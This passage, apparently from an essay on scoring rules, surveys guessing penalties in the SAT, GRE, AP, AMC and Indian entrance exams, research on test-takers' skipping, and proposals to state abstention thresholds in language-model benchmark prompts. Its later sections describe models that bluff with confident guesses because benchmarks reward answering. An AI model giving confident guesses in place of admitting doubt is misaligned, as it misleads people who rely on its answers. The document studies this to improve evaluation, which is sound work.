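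The fraction deducted depended on the number of options. PrepScholar's *How Are SAT Subject Tests Scored*, a guide by a test-preparation company, lists deductions of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 of a point for questions with five, four and three options, which is $1/(k-1)$ for a question with $k$ options. The main SAT's mathematics section also had questions without options, where candidates wrote in a number. Wrong answers to these questions carried no deduction, which makes sense if the deduction is meant only to cancel lucky guesses, since candidates would rarely guess the right number.

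### Why the penalties went

**The GRE General Test** changed first, in October 1981, when it was still called the Aptitude Test. Wild, Swinton and Wallmark (1982), in *A Summary of the Research Leading to the Revision of the Format*, set out the arguments that the GRE Board weighed. Formula scoring had slightly less random error in the reported scores, which is plausible because leaving a question blank avoids the luck that a blind guess adds. Number-right scoring would let candidates know exactly what the best strategy was. The Board and its committees preferred number-right scoring, provided the change did not alter the meaning of the scores.

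Graduate schools compare applicants who sat different versions of the GRE, so ETS had to check whether the change in scoring would break the scale. ETS uses equating, a statistical adjustment that makes a given scaled score stand for the same performance on every version. Angoff and Schrader (1981), in *A Study of Alternative Methods for Equating Rights Scores to Formula Scores*, examined whether equating could also link the two scoring methods without a break in the scale. Their early results for the SAT suggested that any break in the GRE's scale would be small. ETS planned to link old and new versions by giving 30-minute sections with the new directions in April and October 1981.

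The Board kept formula scoring for the GRE's Advanced Tests, which cover single subjects such as chemistry or psychology. Wild and colleagues report an argument for treating these tests differently from the Aptitude Test. The Aptitude Test does not depend on particular courses, so examiners can expect candidates to have some idea about every question. An Advanced Test covers more material than any one degree, so every candidate will meet topics she has never studied, and a penalty might appropriately discourage random guesses on those. The Board also kept the penalty because some technical questions were still open and the future of several Advanced Tests was in doubt.

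**The GRE Subject Tests**, formerly the Advanced Tests, kept the quarter-point deduction for another 36 years. Practice books from this period advised candidates to answer if they could rule out at least one option, and warned that pure guessing was unlikely to help. Candidates who took both the General Test and a Subject Test had to remember to answer every question on the first but guess more carefully on the second. In *Update from the TOEFL and GRE Programs at ETS*, a presentation to Texas graduate schools, Shurts (2017) announced that ETS would drop the deduction from September 2017, and listed as a benefit that candidates could approach both tests in the same way. Candidates were now advised to guess rather than leave a blank. The ETS *Guide to the Use of Scores* (2017) describes number-right scoring for both tests.

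**The AP exams**, which test college-level courses taught in high schools, dropped their penalty for wrong answers in May 2011. The College Board had announced the change on 16 August 2010. Previously, the exams deducted a third of a point for each wrong answer on questions with four options and a quarter of a point on questions with five.

The AP programme switched to number-right scoring for largely administrative reasons. A notice that appears to come from the College Board, reposted as Diamond Bar High School's *Changes In Advanced Placement Exams Announced*, explains that the programme had grown and needed more versions of each exam. Heavily weighted written sections make it harder to keep versions of AP exams comparable, and number-right scoring simplified the process. The notice describes both scoring methods as valid. A College Board representative gave much the same explanation to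 a school newspaper, in Nicholson's *College Board changes scoring of AP exams* (2010).

The College Board also said that the exams would become neither easier nor harder, because it sets the points needed for each grade according to how college students do on the questions in trials. That fixes the overall level of the grades, but it doesn't protect a student who keeps leaving blanks. Suppose two students each know the answers to 40 of 60 five-option questions, and one guesses the rest while the other leaves them blank. Under formula scoring both average 40 points, but under number-right scoring the guesser averages 44. Number-right scoring is fair only if everyone guesses, so what the instructions say about guessing matters a great deal.

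**The SAT** followed in 2016, dropping its penalty for wrong answers. The College Board's president, David Coleman, had announced the plan in a speech (Los Angeles Times, *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers*, 2014). According to the College Board's *Test Specifications for the Redesigned SAT* (2015), the change was meant to make the test more straightforward, help students use their time efficiently, and remove test-taking strategies unrelated to what the test measures. Students could give their best answer to every question without risking a deduction.

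The College Board also cut the number of options from five to four, because its research had found that the fifth added little and sometimes made questions worse. Together, the two changes raised the average value of a blind guess from 0 to 0.25 points. The College Board's *SAT Student Guide* (2022) tells candidates that they won't lose points for guessing. The SAT Subject Tests kept their deductions for wrong answers until the College Board discontinued the tests in 2021.

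These bodies objected to the complications that formula scoring created for candidates, who had to think about strategy, and for the people who had to keep scores comparable from one version of an exam to the next. None of them said that it had failed to correct for chance.

### Exams that still penalise errors or credit blanks

In the United States, the best-known exams that still discourage guessing are the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which give credit for blanks instead of deducting points for errors. In India, three very large entrance exams deduct marks for errors: JEE Main for engineering colleges, NEET for medical colleges and GATE for postgraduate engineering. The table applies the general formula, $t = (b-d)/(a-d)$, to each exam's marks for a correct answer ($a$), a blank ($b$) and an error ($d$). The last column compares a blind guess with a blank, in each exam's marks.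 The Indian rows show the marking for 2025.

| Exam | Options | Correct / blank / wrong | Threshold | Chance of a lucky guess | Average gain from a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, before the 2016 redesign | 5 | 1 / 0 / −1/4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| AP, until 2010, four-option questions | 4 | 1 / 0 / −1/3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| AMC's predecessor, before the late 1980s | 5 | 5 / 1 / 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
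| AMC's predecessor, 1990s | 5 | 5 / 2 / 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −1.0 |
| AMC 10 and 12, mid-2000s, until 2006 | 5 | 6 / 2.5 / 0 | 0.42 | 0.20 | −1.3 |
| AMC 10 and 12, since 2007 | 5 | 6 / 1.5 / 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.3 |
| JEE Main, multiple choice | 4 | 4 / 0 / −1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| JEE Main, numerical answer | none | 4 / 0 / −1 | 0.20 | near 0 | about −1 |
| NEET | 4 | 4 / 0 / −1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
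| GATE, one-mark multiple choice | 4 | 1 / 0 / −1/3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GATE, one-mark numerical answer | none | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0 | near 0 | about 0 |

Blind guessing still raises a candidate's expected score on NEET and on the multiple-choice part of JEE Main. Both exams award 4 marks for a correct answer and deduct 1 for a wrong one. That deduction would cancel the expected gain from guessing if each question had five options, but with four options it would have to be 4/3 marks. The gain is small. A NEET candidate who guesses blindly on 40 of the 180 questions can expect 10 extra marks out of 720, and has a nearly one in five chance of scoring lower than if they had left those questions blank. With so many candidates competing for each place, though, 10 marks can matter. GATE's multiple-choice questions use the deduction that exactly cancels the expected gain, which is 2/3 of a mark on questions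 worth two marks.

The AMC has gone furthest beyond correcting for chance. Its predecessor originally gave 5 points for a correct answer and 1 for a blank, which set the threshold at 0.2, the chance of guessing correctly among five options, as on the old SAT. Doubling the credit for a blank to 2 points raised the threshold to 0.4, so guessing beat leaving a blank, on average, only if the candidate had narrowed the options to two. The 2.5-point credit used in the mid-2000s had the same effect.

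Generous credit for blanks on the AMC 12 gave some students a reason to stop answering. A score of 100 out of 150 qualified a student for the next round, and at 2.5 points per blank, 11 correct answers and 14 blanks were enough ($66 + 35 = 101$). If such a student tried one more question and got it wrong, the score fell below 100. The organisers cut the credit to 1.5 points for 2007, reportedly to stop students from leaving large parts of the paper blank to protect a qualifying score. The same strategy then needed 14 correct answers. A blank paper, which corresponds to the always-abstain baseline, now scores 37.5 points, down from 62.5. At the current threshold of 0.25, a student who can rule out exactly one option breaks even by guessing.

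The qualifying score shows a more general weakness of threshold arithmetic, which applies only to candidates who want the highest average score. A student who only needs 100 points wants the best chance of reaching 100. She should decline some questions she would probably get right if she is just above 100, and take guesses that lose points on average if she is just below it.

JEE Main's penalty on numerical questions is also hard to explain as a correction for chance. The old SAT deducted nothing for a wrong number, and GATE deducts nothing either, because nobody gains much by guessing numbers. JEE Main deducts as much for a wrong number as for a wrong choice among four options. This sets a confidence threshold on an open question, so a candidate who is less than 20% sure of her answer does better to leave it blank.

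### Certainty-based marking

All these exams have a single threshold for each type of question. Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London, developed a scheme with more than one, called certainty-based marking, and used it with medical students from the 1990s. Students choose one of three certainty levels for each answer, which determines how much they gain if they are right and lose if they are wrong.

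| Certainty level | Correct | Wrong | Expected mark if the chance of being right is $p$ | Best choice when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $p$ | $p$ is below 2/3 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | $4p - 2$ | $p$ is between 2/3 and 4/5 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | $9p - 6$ | $p$ is above 4/5 |

A blank scores 0. If $p$ is the student's chance of being right, the expected mark is $p$ at level 1, $4p - 2$ at level 2 and $9p - 6$ at level 3. Levels 1 and 2 are therefore equally good at $p = 2/3$, and levels 2 and 3 at $p = 4/5$. A student who is 75% sure can expect 0.75 marks at level 1, 1 mark at level 2 and 0.75 at level 3. Overstating certainty lowers the expected mark. For example, a student with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 marks on average at level 3 instead of gaining 0.6 at level 1.

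In certainty-based marking, moving from level 1 to level 2 adds 1 mark for a correct answer and takes away 2 for a wrong one. Moving from level 2 to level 3 adds 1 more mark for a correct answer and takes away another 4 for a wrong one. These are the standard penalties for thresholds of 2/3 and 4/5, since $L = t/(1-t)$ gives 2 and 4. Level 1 is ordinary number-right scoring, with a threshold of 0. A certainty-based question is therefore scored as the sum of three threshold questions. A student who picks level 2 is in effect answering at thresholds of 0 and 2/3 and abstaining at 4/5.

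This can be checked with the ten-question example used earlier for models, which has four questions with a 95% chance of success, three with 60% and three with 20%. Someone who chooses certainty levels correctly can expect 10.2 marks from the first four questions, at level 3, and 2.4 from the rest, at level 1, for a total of 12.6. Adding the separate penalty-scale totals at thresholds of 0, 2/3 and 4/5 also gives $6.2 + 3.4 + 3.0 = 12.6$. Choosing level 3 every time would give an expected total of −4.2.

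Of the exams discussed here, certainty-based marking comes closest to questioning a language model at several stated thresholds. Students know the marks in advance, and their choices show what they know and roughly how sure they are. But a wrong answer at level 1 loses no marks, so even a wild guess is worth at least as much as a blank. Students report doubt by choosing a low level, and the examiner still sees their best answer, whereas a model that abstains at a threshold of 2/3 withholds its answer. The scheme suits medical students because the examiner wants to discover confident misconceptions without discouraging tentative attempts, which a teacher can correct.

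### Measuring knowledge and discouraging errors

Language-model evaluators can borrow a well-tested formula from exams, but exams offer little guidance on how large the penalty should be. Formula scoring is meant only to remove the credit that luck would otherwise add, so it has one correct penalty for each number of options. The thresholds that researchers propose for models, often between 0.5 and 0.9, correspond to penalties of 1 to 9 points. Correcting for luck can't justify such penalties on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but they make sense if a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

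The difference is clearest for a candidate with partial knowledge, such as one who has narrowed four options down to two and can't decide between them. Under formula scoring, an answer earns a third of a point on average, which the examiner accepts because the answer reflects some real knowledge. At a threshold of 0.75, the same answer loses a full point on average. An evaluator who sets that threshold accepts that the model will abstain on some questions where it has partial knowledge.

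On open questions, the two purposes require very different penalties. If a question has 365 equally plausible answers, as a birthday does, the correction for chance is 1/364 of a point per wrong answer, or less than 0.003. Applied to OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, it would leave o4-mini ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, by about 23.8 points to 21.9 per 100 questions. The old SAT's quarter-point penalty would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead, by 15.5 to 5.3. That penalty is far larger than a correction for guessing requires, so an evaluator would have to defend it as a judgement that four errors cancel out one correct answer.

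The original formula suits multiple-choice benchmarks better, but it has little effect there. GPQA's science questions have four options, so a model that answers all of them and gets 80% right would have a corrected score of about 73%. If every model answers every question, a fixed penalty of any size leaves their ranking unchanged.

Wrong answers also matter less on the SAT than in the use of language models. The College Board could make number-right scores fair again by telling everyone to guess, and did so, because a wrong answer on the SAT misleads nobody. The same instruction would make benchmark scores fairer between cautious and reckless models if the only aim were to measure knowledge, but developers use the scores to choose models that then answer real questions. Kalai and colleagues compare models with students who bluff on written exams, for instance by giving a precise date where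 "sometime in autumn" would be honest. They argue that students learn the value of admitting doubt once they leave school, whereas evaluators still judge models mainly by exams that penalise it.

The retreat from penalties in American exams is only weak evidence against using them for models. The College Board wanted to remove decisions about when to answer because they had nothing to do with reading or mathematics. For a model that people consult for facts, deciding when to answer is part of the skill being tested. ETS's old argument for keeping the penalty on the Subject Tests seems to fit broad factual benchmarks better, since these will always contain questions about things the model never learned. The objection about strategy does apply to models in one respect. A candidate who misunderstands the rule, or is unusually timid about risk, can score lower than someone who knows no more,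 and the examiner can't tell from the total which of these has happened.

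## How human test-takers respond to guessing penalties

Whether a guessing penalty improves an exam depends on how candidates respond to it. Psychometricians, who study how well tests measure, researched this for much of the twentieth century. Economists took it up later, because answering a question with a deduction for errors is a small gamble. Candidates generally leave more questions blank when wrong answers lose points, but researchers disagree about how far those blanks reflect ignorance.

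### Luck and reliability

The main argument for penalties is that they reduce the effect of luck on scores. Two candidates with the same knowledge can finish several points apart if both guess on the questions they can't answer. If they leave those questions blank to avoid the penalty, the difference disappears.

Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the traditional assumption that candidates either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". He proposed another assumption, under which formula scoring was still clearly better, and published the argument as a journal article in 1975. *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, a 1988 dissertation, sets out the condition: under a penalty, a candidate omits only the questions that she would otherwise answer completely at random. If that holds, the formula score is more reliable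 than the number-right score whenever she omits anything. (A reliable score is one that would come out much the same on another version of the test.)

To see why, suppose she omits $M$ questions with $k$ options each. Under number-right scoring she guesses instead, which adds $M/k$ right answers on average, with a variance of $M(k-1)/k^2$. Multiplying by $k/(k-1)$ puts the number-right score on the same scale as the formula score, and the variance due to luck becomes

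$$\left(\frac{k}{k-1}\right)^2 \frac{M(k-1)}{k^2} = \frac{M}{k-1} .$$

Under the penalty, a test-taker scores zero on the questions she omits, which is also the average score from blind guessing. Omitting them instead of guessing therefore leaves her expected score unchanged and removes the variance due to luck. With five options per question, the standard deviation due to luck is about 3.2 points for 40 blind guesses and 1 point for four.

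The benefit is therefore modest unless candidates would otherwise guess a lot. In *Formula Scoring and Validity*, Lord (1962) had already estimated how much validity (the correlation between scores and whatever the test should predict) a test loses without the formula. The loss in correlation was usually small, but the equivalent change in test length was not always small. Similarly, an increase in reliability from 0.90 to 0.91 looks trivial, but achieving it by adding questions would require about 12% more of them.

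In *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, a teaching guide for test designers, Frary (1988) concluded that studies had not consistently shown benefits or harms from formula scoring, and that both were generally minimal. He thought it was worth considering mainly for tests with severe time pressure and for very difficult tests with low pass marks, because many candidates on these tests can't rule out even one option.

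### Returning to the omitted questions

Researchers can test Lord's assumption by getting candidates to answer the questions they left blank. If these answers are right more often than chance, the candidates knew something about those questions and lost points by omitting them.

Frary summarises several studies of whether test-takers would beat chance on the questions they omit. Cross and Frary (1977) had the same group work under instructions with and without a guessing penalty, and found that answers to questions omitted under the penalty beat chance. How much each person gained was related to personality. Rowley and Traub (1977) reported that candidates who believed they knew nothing about a question still did better than chance on it. By contrast, Angoff and Schrader (1984) compared large, equivalent groups under the two scoring methods and saw no reason to think that answers to the omitted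 questions would have beaten chance. Albanese (1986) reanalysed their data and estimated above-chance success in one phase of the study. He also questioned their use of volunteers.

Bad instructions led some candidates to leave questions blank unnecessarily. For years, examiners told candidates not to guess if they were unsure. The psychometrician Frederick Davis pointed out in 1967 that candidates who ignored this advice would tend to score higher than equally able candidates who followed it. Later instructions encouraged guessing after ruling out an option, but surveys showed that some people still believed random guessing would probably lower their score. Frary warns that others may spend so long deciding whether to guess that they never reach the last questions.

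Budescu and Bar-Hillel's *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) compares real candidates with an ideal one who wants the highest expected score and judges her chances correctly. Answering never lowers the ideal candidate's expected score, so the only advice she needs is "answer everything". Real candidates may have other aims or misjudge what they know, and it is very hard to write instructions that suit them all. Even advising them to answer when they have partial knowledge can backfire, although it usually helps.

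Formula scoring's statistical advantage comes from blank answers, but the ideal candidate has no reason to leave any. The penalty reduces the effect of luck only if some candidates dislike risk or follow an instruction that gains them nothing on average. Budescu and Bar-Hillel favoured number-right scoring because it discourages omissions, so scores depend less on candidates' motives and on how well they judge uncertainty.

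### An experiment on willingness to guess

Most of the early studies could show that candidates skipped too many questions, but not why. Baldiga measured knowledge, confidence and attitude to risk separately in an economics experiment, *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2012; final version 2014). The main sample of 406 people at a Harvard laboratory answered 20 history questions from SAT Subject Test practice papers, with each question cut from five options to four. Depending on their group, participants lost either nothing or a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, and everyone could skip questions.

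With four options, even a blind guess gains slightly on average under the quarter-point penalty, so skipping never raised anyone's expected score.

Participants next accepted or declined 20 bets with stated odds and the same payoffs as the questions. They then answered the 20 questions again, without the option to skip, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. A payment rule rewarded honest estimates. Some groups saw the test described as an SAT exam and others saw only history questions. The table also includes an extra group of 52 people who lost a full point for each error.

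| Penalty for an error | Description of the test | Threshold | Questions skipped, men | Questions skipped, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | either | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1/4 point | history questions | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 1/4 point | SAT exam | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 1 point | history questions | 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

Only one of the 102 people who faced no penalty skipped any questions. Others skipped questions when a wrong answer lost them a quarter of a point, even though a penalty that small gave them no reason to. When participants later had to answer the questions they had skipped, they got 39.1% right, compared with the 25% expected from chance. Skipping therefore lowered their scores by about 0.24 points per skipped question on average. Seeing the questions a second time doesn't seem to explain the above-chance accuracy, since scores in the no-penalty groups did not improve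 between the two rounds.

Lack of confidence doesn't explain the skipped questions either. On average, participants gave their answers to these questions a 54% to 62% chance of being right, depending on their sex and how Baldiga had described the test. These estimates were too high, but their actual chance of being right was still well above the 20% threshold.

Differences in attitude to risk explain some, but less than half, of the gap in guessing between men and women, according to the published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*. Under the quarter-point penalty, any bet with more than a 20% chance of winning was worth taking on average. But the riskiest bet that men accepted had a 39% chance of winning on average, and the riskiest that women accepted had a 43% chance. Baldiga found no reliable difference in confidence. She suggests that men and women may differ in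 whether they find a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance more embarrassing, but the experiment couldn't test this.

The effect on scores was small but measurable. Under the quarter-point penalty, women scored about half a point less out of 20 than men who got the same number right when forced to answer every question, and ranked nearly five places lower in a group of about 150. Once Baldiga took the number of skipped questions into account, sex no longer predicted the score. Among the less knowledgeable half of those who took the "SAT" version with a penalty, men skipped 1.1 questions on average and women 3.1, so the number of blanks was a poor guide to how little these men knew.

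A one-point penalty raised the threshold for answering to 0.5, from 0.2 with a quarter-point penalty, so participants should have skipped more questions. Men skipped more, but the increase was not statistically significant, and women skipped fewer. About 60% of the group answered every question. Baldiga warns that the sample was small and that a few people who left many blanks affected the results. This isn't good evidence that people ignore the size of a penalty, but it also gives no reason to assume that they adjust to it smoothly.

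A pilot study showed that people use an "I don't know" option even when no points or money depend on it. Sixty-six people answered 25 questions and could mark "I don't know, but my guess is" and fill in an answer. Women did so 6.4 times on average and men 3.4 times. Based on the averages, about 38% of the women's guesses and 34% of the men's were right, which is better than chance.

### Deductions for errors and credit for blanks

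Deducting marks for wrong answers and giving an equivalent credit for blanks lead to the same best decision about whether to answer only for test-takers who aim to maximise their average score. Espinosa and Gardeazabal showed in *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* that the equivalence fails for test-takers who dislike risk.

Suppose a candidate values a score of $x$ points at $-e^{-x}$, a standard way to represent dislike of risk, and the examiner wants people to answer when their chance of being right exceeds 50%. Under a one-point deduction, an answer gains or loses a full point compared with a blank, so she answers only if her chance of being right exceeds $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. With half a point for a blank and no deduction, an answer gains or loses only half a point, and the cut-off falls to $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or about 62%. She would therefore leave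 too many blanks under either rule, and more under the deduction.

According to prospect theory, people tend to play safe when they see a choice as a possible gain and take more risks when they see it as a way to avoid a loss. In *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, Bereby-Meyer and colleagues asked participants in three experiments how certain they would need to be before answering. Participants guessed more when the scoring rule drew attention to losses, as the theory predicts. However, Krawczyk (2011), cited by Baldiga, found that in a real microeconomics test, describing the same choice as a gain or a loss had no effect on how often students answered. The wording may matter less to students when a real grade depends on the decision.

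Giving credit for blanks can widen the gender gap in skipped questions. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019), in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, analysed about 10,000 maths tests in which a blank earned a point on half the questions and nothing on the other half. Wrong answers never lost points. Girls left more blanks than boys even where a blank earned nothing, and the gap widened where it earned a point. Girls dropped about ten additional places in the ranking because of the credit.

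### Penalties in real exams

People may behave differently on a laboratory test worth a few dollars than on an exam that decides their career. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, studied Chile's national university entrance exam, which dropped its penalty in 2015. (Coffman previously published as Baldiga.) Before the change, women skipped considerably more questions than men. The study found that removing the penalty narrowed this gap. It also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among high-scoring candidates. Because the change applied to everyone at once, the study compares different years of candidates rather than randomly chosen groups, but the direction of the effect agrees with the laboratory result.

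Evidence from Turkey's entrance exam was more favourable to penalties. In *Hit or Miss?*, Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022) built a mathematical model of how candidates decide whether to answer, and used exam results to estimate their attitudes to risk. They had no record of answers to individual questions, so they inferred skipping from the pattern of total scores. For example, on a 40-question test with five options per question and a quarter-point deduction for each wrong answer, someone who answers everything and gets $R$ right scores $1.25R - 10$, so the possible scores are 40, 38.75, 37.5 and so on. A candidate who skips one question has a different set of possible scores, so an excess of scores in the first set suggests that many people skipped nothing.

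Women and high-ability candidates were more averse to risk, but this had little effect on their scores. The researchers concluded that a higher penalty would make the exam more precise with little effect on gender bias. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, another study of Turkish admissions data, found that women skipped significantly more questions than men only in the quantitative track. Within that track, the gap was larger in maths and reversed in literature. A general dislike of risk can't fully explain this pattern, because the same people behaved differently in different subjects.

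In *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, Perrone and Funk (2016) randomly varied which questions carried a penalty for wrong answers in a real microeconomics exam taken by more than 500 students at a Spanish university. Women did better than men on questions with and without penalties, and their lead was larger on those with penalties. Risk-averse students answered differently but did not score worse overall. Able students did relatively better when wrong answers lost marks.

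These findings can be reconciled, because an effect that is small on average can still matter near the top, where a few points decide who gets a place. In Chile the gains were concentrated among high scorers, and in Turkey the able candidates were the cautious ones. But Conde-Ruiz, Ganuza and García (2020), who studied Spain's entrance exam for medical residencies, suggest that the women who would answer more questions without a penalty are probably not those with the best results. How much a penalty distorts the outcome seems to depend on the exam and the candidates.

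### How large a penalty should be

A larger penalty reduces guessing, and with it the effect of luck on scores, but it also encourages timid candidates to leave more questions blank. Espinosa and Gardeazabal's *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests* (2010) weighs the two effects in simulations based on item response theory, a statistical model that links the chance of a right answer to a candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. Each simulated student chooses the best strategy for their own attitude to risk.

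The best penalty was relatively high. It disadvantaged risk-averse students, but only slightly compared with the measurement error it prevented. The result held when students had partial knowledge, when risk aversion was related to knowledge, and when the exam had a pass mark. This is the strongest theoretical case for penalties, but it assumes that students respond optimally. Baldiga's participants skipped questions even when any answer was worth giving, and the few who faced a larger penalty did not clearly skip more.

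*Empirical Option Weights for Multiple-Choice Items* points out that researchers using similar models have also reached opposite conclusions about the best penalty. One reason for caution is that luck tends to average out over a long test, but a candidate's timidity does not. In Baldiga's data, with a 39.1% success rate and a quarter-point deduction, answering a previously skipped question adds 0.24 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.61. Women facing this penalty skipped 2.8 of the 20 questions, so they gave up about 0.7 points on average and avoided variation from luck with a standard deviation of about 1.0 point. On a 100-question test with the same rate of skipping, they would give up 3.4 points and avoid a standard deviation of only 2.3, so the penalty would do more harm than good for these candidates.

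Direr explains in *How to score a multiple choice test?* that leaving a question blank removes the luck of guessing but introduces a different measurement error. A candidate who hesitates between two options gets the same score as one who has never heard of the topic if both leave the question blank.

Some examiners try to measure partial knowledge by having candidates cross out the options they believe are wrong. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* reports that, compared with an ordinary deduction for wrong answers, this method reduced the share of students who left at least one blank by 28.3% on average but didn't raise average grades.

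### From candidates to language models

The human studies show that people respond to a scoring rule they know about, even when the penalty is too small to justify leaving a question blank. They also show that the decision to leave a blank depends on people's attitude to risk and their misjudgements of how likely they are to be right, as well as on what they know.

A language model's abstentions are also decisions. A model that had learned a fixed habit of answering or abstaining would lose points the same way an unusually bold or timid student does, regardless of what caused the habit.

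Researchers explain people's responses to guessing penalties with proposed causes such as embarrassment, exam anxiety, social expectations and how much someone values a university place. These causes are specific to human lives, and the gender gaps among test-takers give no basis for predicting how a model will behave. A study of human risk aversion also does not show that a model will need 73% confidence to answer when the scoring rule sets the threshold at 50%. Evaluators have to measure the model's threshold directly, and separately for deductions for wrong answers and credits for abstaining.

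The old argument that lucky guesses distort scores is much weaker for large benchmarks. Blind guessing on 20 four-option questions gives a score with a standard deviation of nearly 10 percentage points, but on 4,000 questions it is about 0.7 points.

Baldiga's method applies to language models better than her findings about people do. An evaluator can let a model decline questions under a stated scoring rule, then ask the same questions again and require an answer to each. If more than a share $t$ of the answers to the declined questions are right, the model was declining too readily. If fewer are right, it may still have withheld some answers worth giving, because the declined questions can include a few that it was likely to get right even when its average on them is low.

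## Stating the scoring rule in the question

Exam candidates can usually read the marking scheme before they start, so they know how many points they would lose for a wrong answer when they decide whether to guess. Language models rarely get this information, even on benchmarks that deduct points for errors. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues argue that evaluators should write the scoring rule into the question. They call a question "open rubric" if the test-taker can tell how errors and abstentions affect the score. A question that omits this information has a closed rubric.

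### How the prompts word the rule

About six months before the 2025 preprint, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, using what they called a risk-informing prompt. The prompt contains a multiple-choice question, followed by the points for a correct answer, an incorrect answer and a refusal. The model's stated goal is to score as high as possible, and it can reply with a letter from A to D, or with N to refuse. It has to work out for itself how confident it must be to answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 8 and a refusal scores 0, answering has a positive expected score only when the model is more than 8/9 (about 89%) sure.

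In the preprint's version, which Kalai and colleagues call explicit confidence targets, the model does not have to do this calculation. They suggest adding a statement to each question or to the system message (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The statement begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the reason: a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For a threshold of 0, they suggest an instruction such as "Make your best guess even if you are unsure". They write that earlier researchers mostly applied penalties without mentioning them in the prompt, and they credit Wu and colleagues as a notable exception.

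The *Nature* article gives wordings for both the penalty scale and the credit scale. For a one-point penalty, an evaluator could state the points and add "hence abstain if <50% likely to be correct". Or the evaluator could state the equivalent credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues used the credit wording in their main experiment but reported the results on the penalty scale.

| Prompt | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | How the model learns the threshold |
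|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-informing prompt | 1, for example | 0 | −8, for example | calculates it from the points |
| Explicit confidence target | 1 | 0 | $-t/(1-t)$ | reads it in the prompt |
| Open rubric, credit wording | 1 | $t$ | 0 | the credit equals the threshold |

A model that does badly with the risk-informing prompt may have misjudged how likely its answers were to be correct, or it may have made arithmetic errors. The other two wordings require much less arithmetic, so poor results with them are easier to attribute to misjudgement.

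### One best policy at every threshold

When evaluators hide the penalty, a model can only apply a fixed level of caution, and its rank depends on which penalty they chose. The table shows this effect in the ten-question example from the discussion of thresholds, where a model's best answers have a 95% chance of being right on four questions, 60% on three and 20% on three. It gives the expected totals of four models that have the same best answers and differ only in when they answer.

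| Error penalty | Always answers | Answers when at least 50% sure | Answers when at least 90% sure | Is told the penalty and follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 3 | −5.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 9 | −28.0 | −7.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Each of the three fixed habits outscores the other two at some penalty, while the model that is told the penalty matches the best of them at every level. An evaluator who hides the rule is therefore partly ranking models by how well their habits match an arbitrary number. SimpleQA leaves that number open. Wei and colleagues describe the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible while not attempting those where it isn't confident, but this description doesn't specify how confident it should be.

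Kalai and colleagues argue in the preprint that the penalty would ideally match the harm an error does in real use, but that this harm varies with the problem, the application and its users. Developers would find it hard to agree on a hidden threshold, just as students would object to an exam with an unspecified penalty for errors. If the question states the threshold, the evaluator can mark every model objectively, even if the threshold was chosen somewhat arbitrarily or at random.

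The *Nature* article makes this argument more formally. Let $c$ be a question and $c_t$ the same question with the rule for threshold $t$ added. The claim that "I don't know" is worth exactly 0.75 of a correct answer is hard to defend for $c$, but much more reasonable for $c_{0.75}$ because the person asking has specified that value.

Stating the rule doesn't guarantee a single ranking, though. A model that knows slightly more than another but is badly overconfident about its weaker answers could lead at low thresholds and fall behind at high ones, even if both are told the rule. The preprint claims only that one model "may be best across all thresholds". Open rubrics remove the disagreement between rankings that comes from different default levels of caution, and any change in ranking that remains is evidence about the models' judgement.

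An evaluator can also use stated thresholds to check behavioural calibration, by comparing how often a model is right and wrong as the threshold changes. The model never has to state a confidence level, and the evaluator doesn't have to add up the probabilities of the countless ways of phrasing the same answer. (The preprint's own sentence about this has the inequality backwards, with the model abstaining when its chance of being right is *above* the target. The surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear.)

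### Changing the benchmarks that developers already use

Kalai and colleagues also want evaluators to add the rule to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, instead of writing more specialised hallucination tests. They compare hallucination with a model's habit of opening every reply with "Certainly". A single test can fix that habit because dropping the word has no real effect on other scores, whereas abstaining lowers a model's score on almost every other benchmark. In OpenAI's post about the preprint, they write that even a good hallucination test has little effect against hundreds of benchmarks that reward guessing.

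An example with invented numbers shows when this argument holds. Suppose a developer compares models by their average score on ten benchmarks, and a new method makes a model abstain on the 10% of questions in each where its guesses were right one time in five. On an accuracy benchmark, the method lowers the score by 2 points out of 100. On a benchmark that deducts one point per error, it raises the score by 6, because the model gives up 2 correct answers and avoids 8 wrong ones. With nine accuracy benchmarks and one that penalises errors, the average falls by 1.2 points, which gives the developer a reason to drop the method. The average rises only if at least three of the ten benchmarks penalise errors.

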